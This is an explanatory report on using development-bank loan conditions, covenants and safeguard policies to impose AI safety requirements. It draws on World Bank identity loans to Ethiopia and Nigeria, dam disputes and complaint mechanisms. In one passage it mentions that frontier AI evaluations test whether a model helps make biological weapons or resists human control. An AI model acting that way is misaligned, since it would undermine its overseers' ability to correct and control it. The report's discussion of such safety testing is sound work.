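# Could development finance conditions serve as a channel for AI safety requirements?

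## What can a development lender require in a loan?

Development lenders are publicly owned institutions that lend, invest or give guarantees for development. They fund dams, roads, power plants, schools and digital systems such as national identity registers. Since the 1980s, prompted by disputes over dams, many of them have had safeguard policies, which require a borrower to work out what damage a project could do to people or the environment, and then avoid, reduce or repair it. A lender could in principle use the same contracts to require safety tests of an AI system, reports when it fails, or limits on what the borrower does with it.

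### Lenders and borrowers

Some development lenders, called multilateral development banks, belong to many states. They include the World Bank, the Asian Development Bank (ADB) and the European Investment Bank (EIB), which belongs to the members of the European Union. Others, such as the French Development Agency, belong to a single state. Export credit agencies are also state bodies, but they lend or insure so that foreign buyers can purchase their country's exports, such as servers.

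The World Bank Group has five member organisations, listed in the World Bank's *FY25 Climate Related Disclosures*. The International Bank for Reconstruction and Development (IBRD) lends mainly to middle-income governments, and the International Development Association (IDA) gives cheap credits and grants to the poorest. "The World Bank" usually means these two. The International Finance Corporation (IFC) finances companies. Of the other two, one insures foreign investors and the other settles their disputes with states.

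The parties bound by a loan's conditions depend on who borrows. When a government borrows, it commits its ministries and agencies to the conditions and must make its suppliers comply too. The World Bank's *ESS1 Assessment and Management of Environmental and Social Risks and Impacts*, the first of ten standards for its government borrowers, places contractors under the borrower's "direct control". A ministry that hires a software firm is therefore answerable to the Bank for the firm's work on the project.

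Companies that borrow from IFC sign their own loan agreements. IFC's *ESG Policies and Standards* places IFC's own duties in its Sustainability Policy and its clients' duties in eight Performance Standards. IFC began revising both in 2025, for the first time since 2012, according to *What should IFC prioritize in its updated Sustainability Framework?* by the Bank Information Center, a group that monitors development banks. IFC planned public consultation from April 2026 to March 2028, so the rules that a private AI borrower would have to accept are currently open to change.

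Investors in a large asset, such as a data centre, often create a new company that owns only that asset. The lenders rely on the asset's income for repayment, so they tend to require detailed promises about how the company builds and runs it. These promises give lenders close control over the building, the power supply and the company's accounts, but don't automatically give them control over an AI developer that rents the computers inside.

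A development lender has the least control when it lends through a local bank or fund, called a financial intermediary. The Nordic Development Fund's *Environmental and Social Guidelines* define this as an entity through which the lender finances smaller "subprojects". The lender signs with the intermediary, which then signs with the final borrowers. Safeguards apply to these loans, but the Coalition for Human Rights in Development's *Demystifying Development Finance*, a civil society guide, concludes that banks rarely implement them for such loans.

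### One loan from appraisal to repayment

The European Investment Bank's *Project cycle* divides the life of a loan into seven stages: proposal, appraisal (the lender's examination of the project), approval, signature, disbursement (payment of the money), monitoring and repayment. A loan to Ethiopia shows where requirements enter. In December 2023 the World Bank (2023) announced $350 million from IDA to expand Fayda, a national digital identity system that uses biometric data. Of this, $50 million was a grant for refugees and the communities that host them.

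Lenders use exclusion lists to rule out some activities before appraisal. A lender can also write such a list into a particular agreement. For one project with many subprojects, the World Bank's *Environmental and Social Commitment Plan* makes any listed subproject ineligible.

Under the World Bank's *Environmental and Social Directive/Procedure for Investment Project Financing* (2026), staff classify each project that passes this filter as high, substantial, moderate or low risk, and they can change the classification later. They consider whether harm would be irreversible, how many people it would affect, whether it would cross borders and whether the remedy depends on unproven technology. They can also put a project in a higher risk class if existing legislation does not deal adequately with its risks. Several of these criteria would fit an AI system, though the Bank's own examples of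 infrastructure are dams, power plants, airports and major roads.

An earlier identity loan to Nigeria shows how staff have applied such categories to software. The World Bank's *Nigeria Digital Identification for Development Project* (2020), the appraisal document for a $115 million credit, rated the overall risk high but the environmental and social risk only moderate. Staff applied safeguard policies that predate the present four classes and covered environmental assessment and involuntary resettlement. The Bank addressed the risk to personal data elsewhere in the contract, through conditions on payment.

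After classification, the borrower assesses the likely harm and the Bank reviews the assessment. This means the party that wants the money describes the risks. Bank staff may also agree to postpone some studies until after the board has approved the loan.

The commitment plan sets out what the borrower must do about the findings. A draft by Gambia's Ministry of Finance and Economic Affairs (2025) has the usual layout, with columns for the measure, the deadline and the responsible body. One entry requires a project unit to prepare a training plan by the project's effective date. Much of the wording is fixed, because the template for the World Bank's *Environmental and Social Commitment Plan* contains general undertakings for use "verbatim across all projects". The plan has legal force because the loan agreement requires the borrower to follow it. The World Bank's *Financing Agreement (Ethiopia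 Digital ID for Inclusion and Services Project)* requires Ethiopia to fund its plan, keep enough qualified staff to carry it out, and get written consent before changing it.

Borrowers do push back before they sign. In 2021 negotiations over another loan, for the Ethiopia Digital Foundations Project, the Ethiopian delegation expressed concern about a condition on payment because the country had no policy to govern the awards in question, according to the minutes.

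Officials signed the Fayda agreement on 20 and 21 December 2023, but Ethiopia could not draw on the loan until it met the conditions of effectiveness. It had to satisfy the Bank about its protection of refugees, adopt an operations manual, and adopt interim guidelines on personal data "in form and substance satisfactory to the Association". The guidelines stood in for a data protection law that parliament had not yet passed. The agreement allowed 120 days to meet the conditions, and the Bank's standard terms let it extend such a deadline. The loan took effect on 15 May 2024, nearly four weeks after the 120 days ended, and Ethiopia drew its first $10.29 million at the end of June, as the World Bank's *Ethiopia Digital ID for Inclusion and Services Project* records.

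A disbursement condition works the same way but applies to only part of the money. Nigeria could draw on other parts of its credit, but could not draw funds for enrolling people until the Bank had examined the enrolment system and judged it ready.

Covenants are the promises that last. Ethiopia's include:

- prompt notice to the Bank of any incident likely to have a significant adverse effect on communities, workers, the public or the environment
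- regular reports on the commitment plan, with any corrective measures
- a grievance mechanism for people whom the project affects
- a working digital identity institution within two years of the effective date, and a working data protection commission within three

Every World Bank loan, credit and grant agreement also incorporates the Bank's *General Conditions*, which have separate versions for IBRD and IDA borrowers. The IBRD version (World Bank, 2018) requires borrowers to keep records, send progress reports, submit to independent audits of their accounts, and let Bank staff visit sites and examine equipment and documents.

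Staff use those rights when they supervise a project. The World Bank's *Ethiopia Digital ID for Inclusion and Services Project Implementation Support Review* (2026) reports the findings of a team that visited Addis Ababa in March 2026. By then the Bank had paid out $60.5 million. The team rated progress satisfactory and agreed a list of tasks, all with a responsible body and most with a date. Ethiopia had turned its identity programme into a state-owned enterprise ahead of the two-year deadline. The data protection commission meant to oversee the database was still not fully running, although more than 39 million people had already registered for Fayda, the digital ID. Nobody had broken the agreement, which gave Ethiopia until May 2027 to get the commission running and allowed registration to go ahead in the meantime.

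The project closes in January 2029, but Ethiopia's covenants other than payment run for twenty years from signature and so continue well past construction. If environmental or social measures remain unfinished at closing, Bank rules require staff to agree a further plan with the borrower and check on it at least every six months, though by then the Bank has no money left to withhold.

### What the lender can do about a breach

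Staff normally begin by agreeing a corrective plan. Stronger remedies become available in roughly the order below. The time limits come from the standard terms for IBRD loans.

| Remedy | When the lender can use it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective plan | Staff find that the borrower has fallen short | The borrower agrees to put the problem right by set dates |
| Withheld payment | The borrower has not met a condition of effectiveness or disbursement | The money stays with the lender; no breach is necessary |
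| Suspension | The borrower fails to perform an obligation | Withdrawals stop, wholly or in part, until the failure ends or the lender lifts the suspension |
| Cancellation | A suspension has lasted 30 days without a break | The borrower loses the unpaid amount |
| Early repayment | A breach continues for 60 days after notice | The lender can call in all or part of what it has already paid |

The Bank can also reclaim money that a borrower spent in breach of the agreement. It can suspend one loan because the borrower broke the terms of another, so a government with a dozen projects under way has more to lose from a breach.

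Loan agreements can name extra grounds for suspending a loan or demanding early repayment. If Ethiopia fails to get its data protection commission working in time, the Bank may suspend the loan, and if the failure continues for 60 days after notice, it may demand early repayment. This is a strong sanction, but the Bank doesn't have to use it. Under the standard terms, the Bank "may" suspend, cancel or call in a loan, and it keeps its rights if it waits.

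Disputes go to three arbitrators, whose award is final. The arbitration clause does not itself authorise a court to enforce an award against a member state, so the Bank's main practical power over a government is to withhold undisbursed money and future loans. People harmed by a project are not parties to the agreement, but they can complain to the lender's own accountability mechanism, which is independent of its management.

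Other lenders use similar terms, so a clause drafted for one would not look out of place in the others' contracts. IFAD (2009), the United Nations fund for rural development, based many of its general conditions on IBRD's, and the OPEC Fund's *General Conditions for Public Sector Loans* (2025) also provide for suspension, cancellation and early repayment. The ECOWAS Bank for Investment and Development, a West African lender, devotes a chapter to these remedies in both its *General Conditions Sovereign Entities* and its separate *General Conditions Non Sovereign Entities*.

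### Conditions on a project and conditions on a government

Safeguard conditions govern how the borrower builds and runs the project and treats the people around it. Lenders use policy conditions to seek changes in the country's laws or policies. The purest form is policy lending, in which a lender supports the general budget of a government that has carried out agreed reforms. The Coalition for Human Rights in Development points out that safeguards do not apply to policy lending or technical assistance. An AI requirement that existed only in a safeguard policy would therefore not cover either.

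Nigeria's identity loan included both kinds of condition. The Bank's check on the enrolment system was a condition on the project. For the same money, the Bank also required Nigeria to enact a data protection law whose content satisfied the Bank. For a later category of enrolment spending, it required an amended identity law. The project's coordinator, Solomon Odole, said in Biometric Update's *Data security rules needed for Nepalese digital ID, Nigeria's World Bank funding* that "we cannot do certain things" until the law is in place.

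The World Bank's *Restructuring Paper on a Proposed Project Restructuring* reports the results. Nigeria enacted the data protection law and set up an accompanying commission in June 2023, more than three years after the Bank approved the credit. The Bank accepted the enrolment system in March 2024, after Nigeria had upgraded the software and tested the system with security audits and penetration tests, in which specialists try to break in. The law also gave Nigeria access to money from the French Development Agency and the EIB, which together had committed $315 million. The Bank's condition therefore governed nearly four times as much money as the Bank itself contributed.

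Staff counted 22 months of delay and named the data protection condition as one cause, along with slow parliamentary approval of the borrowing, late recruitment and turnover among project coordinators. By June 2024 Nigeria had drawn 37 percent of the credit. The World Bank's *Nigeria Digital Identification for Development Project* later put the share at 53 percent and the closing date at 30 June 2026. Staff had expected the amended identity law by September 2024. Digital Policy Alert's *National Identity Management Commission Act (Repeal and Enactment) Bill 2024 (HB1281)* records that the president signed a new identity act on 26 June 2026, four days before the closing date.

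It is hard to say how much of this the loan caused, because Nigerians had been working on a data protection bill for years before the Bank made it a condition. The effect of the project condition is easier to see, because the Bank set the test, the agency fixed its system, and the Bank then released the money.

### What AI conditions would mean

Software that matches faces or fingerprints is a form of AI, so loans for identity systems are already closely related to AI safety. They also offer simple examples to explain the terms AI safety specialists use.

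An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards hold. For example, testers might run photographs of several thousand residents through face-matching software and count how often it confuses two people. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or comes close to it. The software might reject a pensioner's face, for instance, leaving her without her payment. A deployment limit restricts who may use a system, where, for what purpose or with what permissions. An identity agency might be allowed to use the software to confirm that a person at the counter is who she claims to be, but not to search for faces in a crowd.

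OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is a frontier developer, meaning a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Evaluations of its models check for dangers that an identity agency has little reason to test for, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or resisting human control. These dangers differ from the privacy breaches and discrimination that lenders already recognise, so a clause written for one set of harms may not address the other.

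A loan condition does not have to wait for a legislature, which makes it attractive to people who want AI safety rules. Before Ethiopia had a data protection law, its interim guidelines bound the telecom companies, banks and other partners that register people for Fayda, the national digital ID. The standard IBRD terms make the parties' obligations enforceable even where national law conflicts with them. A lender could require an evaluation or an incident report in the same way in a country with no AI law.

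The loan also pays for some of what it requires. Ethiopia's loan covers the cost of setting up the data protection commission and of independent audits of security and software code, and Bank staff return to check progress. A statute alone provides neither funding nor inspection visits. But staff can supervise only what they understand, and the specialists on the March 2026 mission worked on digital systems, procurement, finance, and environmental and social questions. Testing an advanced AI model would require other skills. The contract also binds only those who sign it and those they can bind in turn, so a developer that neither borrows from a development lender nor sells to its borrowers has no duty to meet its terms.

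## How did disputes over dams produce safeguard policies?

In March 1985 the World Bank suspended payments on a road project in the Brazilian Amazon because of environmental and social damage, the first time it had done so for that reason. American groups that had campaigned against the road then turned to dams in India and Nepal. The safeguard rules that lenders use today grew largely out of these disputes.

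### Polonoroeste and the first suspension

Polonoroeste was a Brazilian programme to pave 1,500 kilometres of dirt road and settle farmers along it, in an area about the size of Great Britain. The Bank approved five loans for it between 1981 and 1983, worth $457 million. In *Boulevard of broken dreams*, Wade (2011) used internal memos and interviews to work out how the Bank came to approve the loans and then stop payments.

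Brazil mainly wanted the road. Bank staff also wanted clinics, farm services, forest reserves and protected land for indigenous peoples, and thought paying for the road would give them the leverage to get these. They also argued that Brazil would pave the road with or without the Bank, and would do more damage alone. The Bank's own evaluators later disagreed, concluding that Brazil could not have paved it nearly as fast without the loans.

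Some staff objected from the start. At the April 1981 meeting that cleared the first loans for negotiation, one vice president argued that the Bank could always suspend payments if Brazil broke its covenants. Somebody laughed, and somebody asked, "Since when have we suspended?" In June, James Lee, the Bank's environmental adviser, pointed out in a memo that 0.18 percent of the programme's budget went to environmental protection and 2.1 percent to tribal peoples. Lee's director sent the memo back with a note that another vice president did not want to discuss such details.

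Contractors finished paving the road within three years, while almost everything else fell behind. The area's population rose from about 620,000 in 1982 to 1.6 million in 1988. Squatters, loggers and others invaded at least 15 of the 37 indigenous reserves. By then the Bank had paid out most of the money, so it had little left to withhold. Wade points out that the Bank could have tied payments for the road to progress on the rest of the programme, but did not. In October 1983 staff told the board that the earlier phases were going to plan, and the board approved the last loan.

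Pressure then grew outside and inside the Bank. According to Cultural Survival, an indigenous rights group, the US environmental group Natural Resources Defense Council drafted a letter to the Bank's president and sent it to organisations in the United States, Brazil and Europe for support. Thirty-one groups signed the final version in October 1984, according to Multinational Monitor. Inside the Bank, new managers with no stake in defending the project sent out a review team. It reported in February 1985 that Brazil had broken its commitments to small farmers and lacked the political will to protect forests and indigenous land. A few staff passed information to the campaigners and smuggled one campaigner into the building at night to read the files.

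The Bank then suspended payments in March. Senator Robert Kasten, who chaired the subcommittee that handled US money for the Bank, met the Bank's president about the project only after the payments had stopped. Brazil's first civilian government in twenty years had also just taken office, and it could treat the suspension as a judgment on the military government it replaced. The Bank resumed payments in August, after Brazil had produced an action plan and removed settlers from one of the reserves.

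Over the next four years Brazil marked out most of the reserves and built some of the missing clinics and schools. But the Bank's evaluators found that conditions in late 1989 were "not very different" from those of late 1984, because loggers, prospectors and settlers kept invading. The suspension had more effect on the Bank itself. In 1987 its new president, Barber Conable, set up a central environment department and used Polonoroeste to explain why the Bank needed one.

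### Congress and the US vote

The campaigners put pressure on the Bank through its funding. IDA, the part of the Bank that lends to the poorest countries, relies on contributions that richer governments renew every few years, and Congress must approve the US share. Peterson (2010) describes in *Narmada Dams Controversy* how campaigners used these votes in the late 1980s to press for stronger environmental rules. They also learned to use US freedom of information law to get information from the Treasury that the Bank would not give them.

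In December 1989 Congress passed the Pelosi amendment, named after its sponsor, Representative Nancy Pelosi. It concerns the US executive director, who represents the United States on a development bank's board. Under the present wording in the U.S. Code's *Assessment of environmental impact of proposed multilateral development bank actions*, the Treasury must tell the director not to vote for any proposal likely to have a significant impact on the environment unless two things have happened at least 120 days before the vote:

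- The borrower or the bank has completed an assessment of the impacts and of alternatives to the project, and the board has received it.
- Affected groups and local organisations have had access to the assessment or a full summary.

The United States cannot block an ordinary World Bank loan alone, so the amendment works mainly by setting a deadline. A bank that wants American support must publish the assessment four months before its board meets, which gives opponents time to use it. However, PEER, a US campaign group, alleges that the Treasury told the agency monitoring the rule to leave unwelcome findings out of its reports to Congress, and that harmful projects got American support as a result.

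### Sardar Sarovar

The Sardar Sarovar dam stands on the Narmada River in the Indian state of Gujarat. Its planners intended it to be 455 feet high, supply drinking water to about 30 million people and feed one of the largest irrigation systems in the world. In March 1985, the same month it suspended payments to Brazil, the Bank approved $450 million for the project, with $300 million for the dam and its power station and the rest for canals.

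The people who would lose their homes were promised unusually good terms. Earlier Indian projects had paid cash, if anything, and many of those displaced ended up as landless labourers or in city slums. In 1979 an Indian tribunal ruled that each displaced family should instead get at least two hectares of farmland, a house plot and a village with a school, a well and a dispensary. It counted every adult son as a separate family. The Bank's agreements contained 16 covenants on resettlement, including a requirement that the states carry out a plan that satisfied the Bank.

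The tribunal gave land only to people who held legal title, but many in the valley were tribal people who farmed government land without it. The Bank's loan paid for none of the resettlement, according to the World Bank's *Project Completion Report* (1995). Nobody had properly counted the people affected, either. The Bank's appraisal listed 10,758 families, and India later put the number at about 41,000, partly because it now counted adult sons separately.

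Local groups in Gujarat began to organise around these gaps before the Bank had approved anything. Large rallies in March 1984 led Bank officials to send an anthropologist, Thayer Scudder, to look at the resettlement plans, and he agreed with most of the groups' complaints. Gujarat's officials realised that the protesters could delay the loan, and in 1987, after several more years of demonstrations, the state extended its offer of land to people without title. Peterson's account suggests that the loan helped the protesters by letting them complain to a lender the state could not ignore.

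Madhya Pradesh and Maharashtra, the two upstream states, made no comparable offer, although most of the people the dam would displace lived there. Villagers in both states joined the Narmada Bachao Andolan (Save the Narmada Movement), founded in 1989, which opposed the dam altogether. In January 1991 about 5,000 of its supporters spent three weeks in a standoff with police and pro-dam demonstrators at the Gujarat border. Human Rights Watch (1992) described an "increasingly repressive campaign" by the state governments against such protests. Campaigners abroad urged the Bank to change the project or withdraw from it, and several Western governments began to doubt whether the Bank should lend more. Japan withdrew its finance for the turbines, citing the failures of resettlement.

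In September 1991 the Bank commissioned its first independent review of a project it had financed. Bradford Morse, a former US congressman and former head of the United Nations Development Programme, chaired the review, with the Canadian lawyer Thomas Berger as deputy. The Bank paid about $945,000 for it, but the reviewers chose their own consultants. They worked for more than nine months, held meetings in dozens of villages, and gathered much of the basic data themselves because neither the Bank nor India had it.

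The reviewers reported in June 1992 that the project would affect at least 240,000 people, 100,000 through the reservoir and 140,000 through the canals. Most of those in the path of the reservoir would not receive what the Bank's own standards required, and the Bank had approved the loans when there was no resettlement provision for people along the canals. India had still not produced an environmental work plan that the loan agreement required by the end of 1985. Officials had instead let studies proceed alongside construction, which the reviewers thought undermined the studies because each month of building left fewer choices open. The reviewers also calculated that the dam could not deliver water and power as planned.

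Morse and Berger recommended that the Bank "step back" and that construction stop until the missing studies were complete. They did not ask the Bank to stop funding the project or to adopt new rules. "The problem isn't with the guidelines, but with the failure to observe them," Morse told reporters, according to a World Bank staff memo, *Morse Commission and Environmental Defense Fund Press Conferences* (1992).

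The Bank's management accepted many of the findings but wanted to carry on. In October, Morse and Berger wrote to the Bank's president to complain that management's paper for the board misrepresented their report. For example, management had told the board that staff had discussed the river's hydrology "at length" with the review's specialists. The letter from the Independent Review (1992) describes these discussions as a few phone calls, during which the Bank's representative did not have the daily river-flow figures.

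Ten days later the board voted to continue, on conditions. India had to count the affected people, write a resettlement plan for each state and acquire land by 31 March 1993, or the Bank would suspend payments. On the board, Germany, Canada, Japan, Norway and Australia had suggested stopping payments for the dam itself, while China, Libya and Kuwait wanted to reject the Morse report (Down To Earth, *International opinion divided on funding*, 1993). Hundreds of citizens' groups threatened to lobby governments to cut the Bank's funds.

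On 29 March, two days before the deadline, India asked the Bank to cancel the remaining $181.5 million. Indian officials disagreed about the reason. A water ministry official said India expected the Bank to give in to its donors even if India met every target (Probe International, 1993), while the finance ministry denied that pressure had played any part. The government told Parliament that it had substantially met the targets and was leaving because others had politicised the project (Parliament of India, 1993). The Bank later agreed that India had met a substantial part of the targets, though Madhya Pradesh had still not acquired 2,000 hectares of land for resettlement. Because India left first, the Bank never had to decide whether to carry out its threat.

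The day after the request, the Bank's general counsel, Shihata (1993), reminded colleagues in *Office Memorandum from Ibrahim Shihata (Sardar Sarovar)* that the loan agreement, and India's obligations under it, remained in force despite the cancellation. In practice, the Bank could do little to enforce it. Six years later, its India director wrote that the Bank would "continue to urge" the government to meet its obligations. The dam was about half built when the Bank's money stopped. India's Supreme Court halted construction in 1995 and allowed it to resume in 2000, and Prime Minister Narendra Modi inaugurated the finished dam in September 2017.

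### The Inspection Panel and Arun III

On the day Morse and Berger presented their report, two American groups, the Environmental Defense Fund and the International Rivers Network, called for a permanent body to hear complaints about Bank projects. Lori Udall, a lawyer at the Environmental Defense Fund, estimated that it would cost about $5 million a year. Barney Frank, who chaired the House subcommittee responsible for the Bank, made US money for IDA depend on the Bank creating such a body. In September 1993 the Bank's board created the Inspection Panel, which investigates complaints that the Bank has broken its own policies.

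The Inspection Panel's first case concerned Arun III, a hydroelectric dam that Nepal wanted to build in a remote Himalayan valley. *World Bank chief to refuse Nepali request for Arun dam* (Chatterjee, 1995) gives its capacity as 201 megawatts and its cost as $764 million. Several Nepalese citizens complained in late 1994, before the Bank had approved the loan. In February 1995 the board let the Panel investigate whether the Bank had followed its policies on environmental assessment, indigenous peoples and resettlement. The Panel delivered its report on 21 June (Inspection Panel, 1995).

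Six weeks later James Wolfensohn, who had just become the Bank's president, withdrew from the project. In a statement quoted in Nepalnews' *A Decade After Arun Debacle Hurting The Poor*, he explained that "the risks to Nepal were too great", and he did not say that anyone had broken the rules. Criticism had come from inside the Bank as well as from campaigners. Udall quotes Karcher, a Bank insider who complained that staff had put all their energy into making the case for the dam and none into alternatives. This makes it hard to tell how much the Panel's report influenced his decision, but the timing suggests that it mattered.

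The three projects differ most in how much had already been built. The Bank suspended payments to Brazil after the road was finished, so it withheld little that Brazil still needed. India could afford to finish its half-built dam. Nepal had not started building, and that October it asked the Bank to reconsider, without success.

### From separate policies to common standards

The Bank had some rules before any of these disputes became public. Its resettlement policy dates from 1980, so Morse could fault the Bank for ignoring its own guidelines. The disputes led the Bank to add rules, word them more firmly and create a body to check that they were followed.

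| Year | Change |
|---|---|
| 1980 | World Bank policy on people displaced by projects |
| 1982 | World Bank policy on tribal peoples |
| 1989 | World Bank directive on environmental assessment |
| Late 1990s | World Bank groups these and other rules as "safeguard policies" |
| 2006 | IFC adopts its Performance Standards for companies |
| 2012 | IFC's revised Performance Standards take effect |
| 2018 | World Bank's Environmental and Social Framework takes effect for new projects |

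By the mid-1990s the Bank's rules were scattered across separate policies. In 1995, people in Rondônia, the state at the end of the Polonoroeste road, complained to the Inspection Panel about the Bank's next project there. Their complaint, circulated as *Planafloro/Insp.Panel*, cited policies on forests, wildlands, indigenous peoples, supervision and the suspension of payments. A separate dam safety policy required independent experts to review large dams.

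In 2006, IFC's Performance Standards separated clients' duties from IFC's own. The standards also covered labour conditions and the health and safety of nearby communities, which the World Bank's older policies had mostly left out. The World Bank made a similar change for governments with its Environmental and Social Framework, which its board approved in 2016 after four years of consultation. The Bank began applying the framework in October 2018. Some campaigners thought the Bank was weakening its rules. The Bretton Woods Project's *CSO land rights and resettlement* (2014), the notes of a meeting held that year, records the view that the draft standard on indigenous peoples offered less protection than the old policy.

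Wade observes that the safeguard policies of the 1990s all dealt with subjects on which the Bank's reputation was at risk. The Bank had faced no embarrassment over fingerprinting when it wrote them. This helps explain why the identity loan it approved for Nigeria under these older policies in 2020 had safeguards for resettlement but none for errors in fingerprint software.

### What moved the lenders, and what AI projects have

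Many histories credit American campaigners with the safeguard policies. Wade thinks this leaves out the staff who wrote critical memos for years and then leaked them. The evidence from Polonoroeste supports him, because the Bank might well have kept paying without the internal review and the change of managers. But staff had been objecting since 1980, and they began to succeed only when campaigners could take their objections to Congress. Local protest mattered most in India, where it secured land for people without title and made it impossible to present the dam as popular with those it displaced. Donors' control of IDA's money was the most important factor in creating the Inspection Panel.

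Some of these pressures also apply to loans for AI. Groups such as the Bank Information Center and the Coalition for Human Rights in Development already monitor the lenders, and IFC is consulting on new Performance Standards until 2028. People harmed by an identity system can complain to the Inspection Panel, which settlers in Rondônia could not do in 1985. Donor governments still influence the banks' safeguards, though the OECD's *Managing environmental risks in development banks and development finance institutions* finds that their engagement varies and often depends on their expertise.

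AI projects have no equivalent of the Pelosi amendment. The amendment applies to significant effects on the environment, so it could cover a large data centre because of its power and water use, but it would not require anyone to test the software running there. A legislature that wanted such tests could copy the amendment's design, replacing the environmental assessment with an AI evaluation and keeping the 120 days for outsiders to read it.

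Local protest would be harder to reproduce with AI. Villagers on the Narmada knew which houses would flood, and they lived near one another. A pensioner whose face is rejected by software may not know that software was the cause, or that it has rejected hundreds of others across the country. If a model could help someone make a weapon, there is no affected community to organise until after the harm is done.

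The lenders also have fewer staff who could warn of problems. In 1981 the Bank employed soil scientists who could see that the plans for Rondônia were unsound, and an environmental adviser who repeatedly said so. The team that visited Ethiopia in March 2026 listed no specialist in testing advanced AI models.

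## What can people harmed by a financed project do?

People who lose land or income to a financed project did not sign the loan agreement, so they cannot suspend the loan or demand early repayment. They can complain to the borrower or to the lender's staff and, if that fails, to the lender's accountability mechanism. The World Bank Group has three of these. The Inspection Panel and the Dispute Resolution Service handle complaints about projects funded by loans to governments. The Compliance Advisor Ombudsman (CAO) handles complaints about companies that IFC finances and projects that the Multilateral Investment Guarantee Agency (MIGA) insures. In June 2026 the group's boards voted to merge all three, but each still works under its own rules.

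### A complaint to the Inspection Panel

The Panel has three members of different nationalities, who each serve one five-year term. They investigate the Bank, not the borrower, so a complaint must allege that the Bank broke its own policies and that this has harmed the complainants or is likely to. The Bank's board adopted the current procedure in a March 2025 resolution (World Bank, 2025).

Suppose a road that the Bank finances cuts two farmers off from their fields. They can complain to the Panel, which requires at least two affected people. Both must be in the borrowing country, and they must already have raised the problem with the Bank's management and found the answer inadequate. A local organisation can complain for them. A foreign one can do so only if they have no suitable local representative and the board agrees. If the board approved the project after early September 2020, they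 can complain until fifteen months after the loan closes.

Management has 21 working days to show that it followed the policies or will now do so. The Panel then has 21 working days to decide whether the complaint is eligible and whether to recommend an investigation. It cannot investigate without approval from the Bank's board, which represents the member governments, including the borrower's. The board should approve the investigation without judging the complaint's merits. It may discuss only technical points, such as whether the complainants are in the borrowing country.

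Once the board approves an investigation, the Dispute Resolution Service first offers the farmers and the government mediation, and reports their answer within 30 working days. Mediation can last up to a year, or eighteen months if both sides want more time. If they settle, the Panel closes the case without ruling on whether the Bank broke its policies. If either side refuses mediation or withdraws from it, the Panel investigates.

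Panel members can question Bank staff and read the Bank's records, but they need the government's consent to visit the country. They compare the farmers' position with what it would have been without the project. A farmer who expected a better road and didn't get one has no case unless the project left him worse off.

The Panel reports to the board, and management has six weeks to propose an action plan. Management must consult the farmers about the plan and get the government's agreement to anything the government would have to do. The Panel makes no recommendations, and may comment only on how well management consulted. The farmers can read the full report at the nearest Bank office on two consecutive working days, after signing a confidentiality agreement, but may not copy it. The Bank publishes the report within two weeks of the board's discussion. Management then monitors its own plan,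 unless the board asks the Panel or the Bank's internal auditors to check.

### A complaint to CAO

CAO is easier to approach. One person can complain, and CAO checks only that IFC or MIGA has a stake in the project, that the complaint concerns environmental or social harm, and that the project may have affected the complainant. CAO then talks to the complainant and the company, who can go to mediation if both agree. Otherwise the case goes to compliance review. CAO first looks for signs of harm and of a breach, and if it finds both, it investigates whether IFC followed its own policy and supervised the client properly.

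CAO can investigate without the board's permission. It can also open a case without a complaint, as it did in September 2020 over Bridge International Academies, an African chain of private schools that IFC had backed.

The figures below come from the *Draft Report for Public Consultation* (2026) of a task force that the group's boards commissioned before deciding on the merger.

| | Inspection Panel and Dispute Resolution Service | CAO |
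|---|---|---|
| Who can complain | Two or more people in the borrowing country | Anyone whom the project may have harmed |
| Starting a case without a complaint | Only if the board or one of its directors asks | Yes |
| Who approves an investigation | The Bank's board | CAO |
| When the parties can choose mediation | After the board approves an investigation | Before any investigation |
| Recommendations | None | Yes |
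| Open cases, financial year 2026 | 14 | 46 |
| Budget, financial year 2026 | $10.2 million | $15.2 million |
| Staff | 21 | 43 |

Of these open cases, 20 were already in monitoring. The World Bank's Inspection Panel had received 186 complaints from 56 countries by May 2026, about six a year, according to *The World Bank Wants to Change the Way It Manages Complaints* (2026), an Inter Press Service article by Daniel Bradlow and David Hunter, law professors who were involved in setting up the Panel. In the 2025 financial year, the Panel processed eight complaints and registered six, according to its report *Agility and Resilience During Change*. The Bank's management handles hundreds of complaints a year through its own grievance service.

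The Panel regards itself as a last resort and fears that looser entry rules would bring too many cases. The task force disagreed because it found that the Panel's entry rules were more restrictive than those of comparable banks and that its caseload was low for the number of projects the Bank finances.

Reliable figures for remedy are much harder to find. The task force wrote that "numerous" cases at the Panel and CAO had led to action, but gave no total. CAO's surveys cover 23 mediated cases from 2017 to 2024. Companies and local residents both rated the process and the outcome at roughly 7 to 8 out of 10, while NGOs that had complained gave 5 to 7. The company had agreed to talk in all of these cases, so the ratings probably make the system look better than it is. One person who had complained to the Panel told the task force that the action plan did not resolve what mattered most to the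 community.

### Tata Mundra

Villagers in the Indian state of Gujarat took a dispute with IFC from CAO to the US Supreme Court. In April 2008 IFC approved a $450 million loan to Coastal Gujarat Power, a subsidiary of Tata Power, for a 4,000-megawatt coal-fired plant near the port of Mundra. The loan agreement required the company to follow an environmental and social action plan, and let IFC withdraw its support if the company did not. The plant takes in seawater for cooling and returns it, warmer, to the Gulf of Kutch, where fishing families live along the shore for much of the year.

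In June 2011 an association of fishworkers complained to CAO that the plant threatened their catch, their air and their access to the sea. After a compliance review, CAO reported in October 2013 that IFC had not made sure the company identified and consulted the seasonal fishing families, so nobody had properly assessed what the plant would do to them. CAO also criticised IFC's review of air pollution and the warm water, and its failure to consider the plant's effects together with those of neighbouring industries.

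By then all five generating units were running. IFC's management disputed much of the report and offered an action plan that relied heavily on further studies. CAO monitored the case and reported in 2015 and 2017 that IFC had still not dealt with important findings. Bradlow and Hunter list an Indian coal plant among CAO's failures and write that IFC "ignored" the finding. If they mean Mundra, "ignored" is a little harsh, since IFC did respond, but the studies did not compensate anyone.

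In April 2015, fishermen, farmers, a village council and the fishworkers' association sued IFC in Washington, where it is based, for negligence, nuisance, trespass and breach of contract. Two courts dismissed the case, ruling that IFC had absolute immunity. A 1945 US law gives international organisations the "same immunity" from suit as foreign governments. That immunity was almost total in 1945, but since 1976 US law has allowed people to sue foreign governments over their commercial activities. The courts had to decide whether IFC had the immunity governments had in 1945 or the narrower immunity they have now.

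In February 2019, the US Supreme Court ruled seven to one in *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* that an organisation like IFC has the same immunity from lawsuits that foreign governments have today. Justice Breyer, in dissent, feared that lawsuits would hamper the organisations' work. Chief Justice Roberts, for the majority, replied that member states could write stronger immunity into an organisation's charter, and that not all development lending would necessarily count as commercial. A claimant would also have to show that the suit was based on commercial activity with a sufficient connection to the United States.

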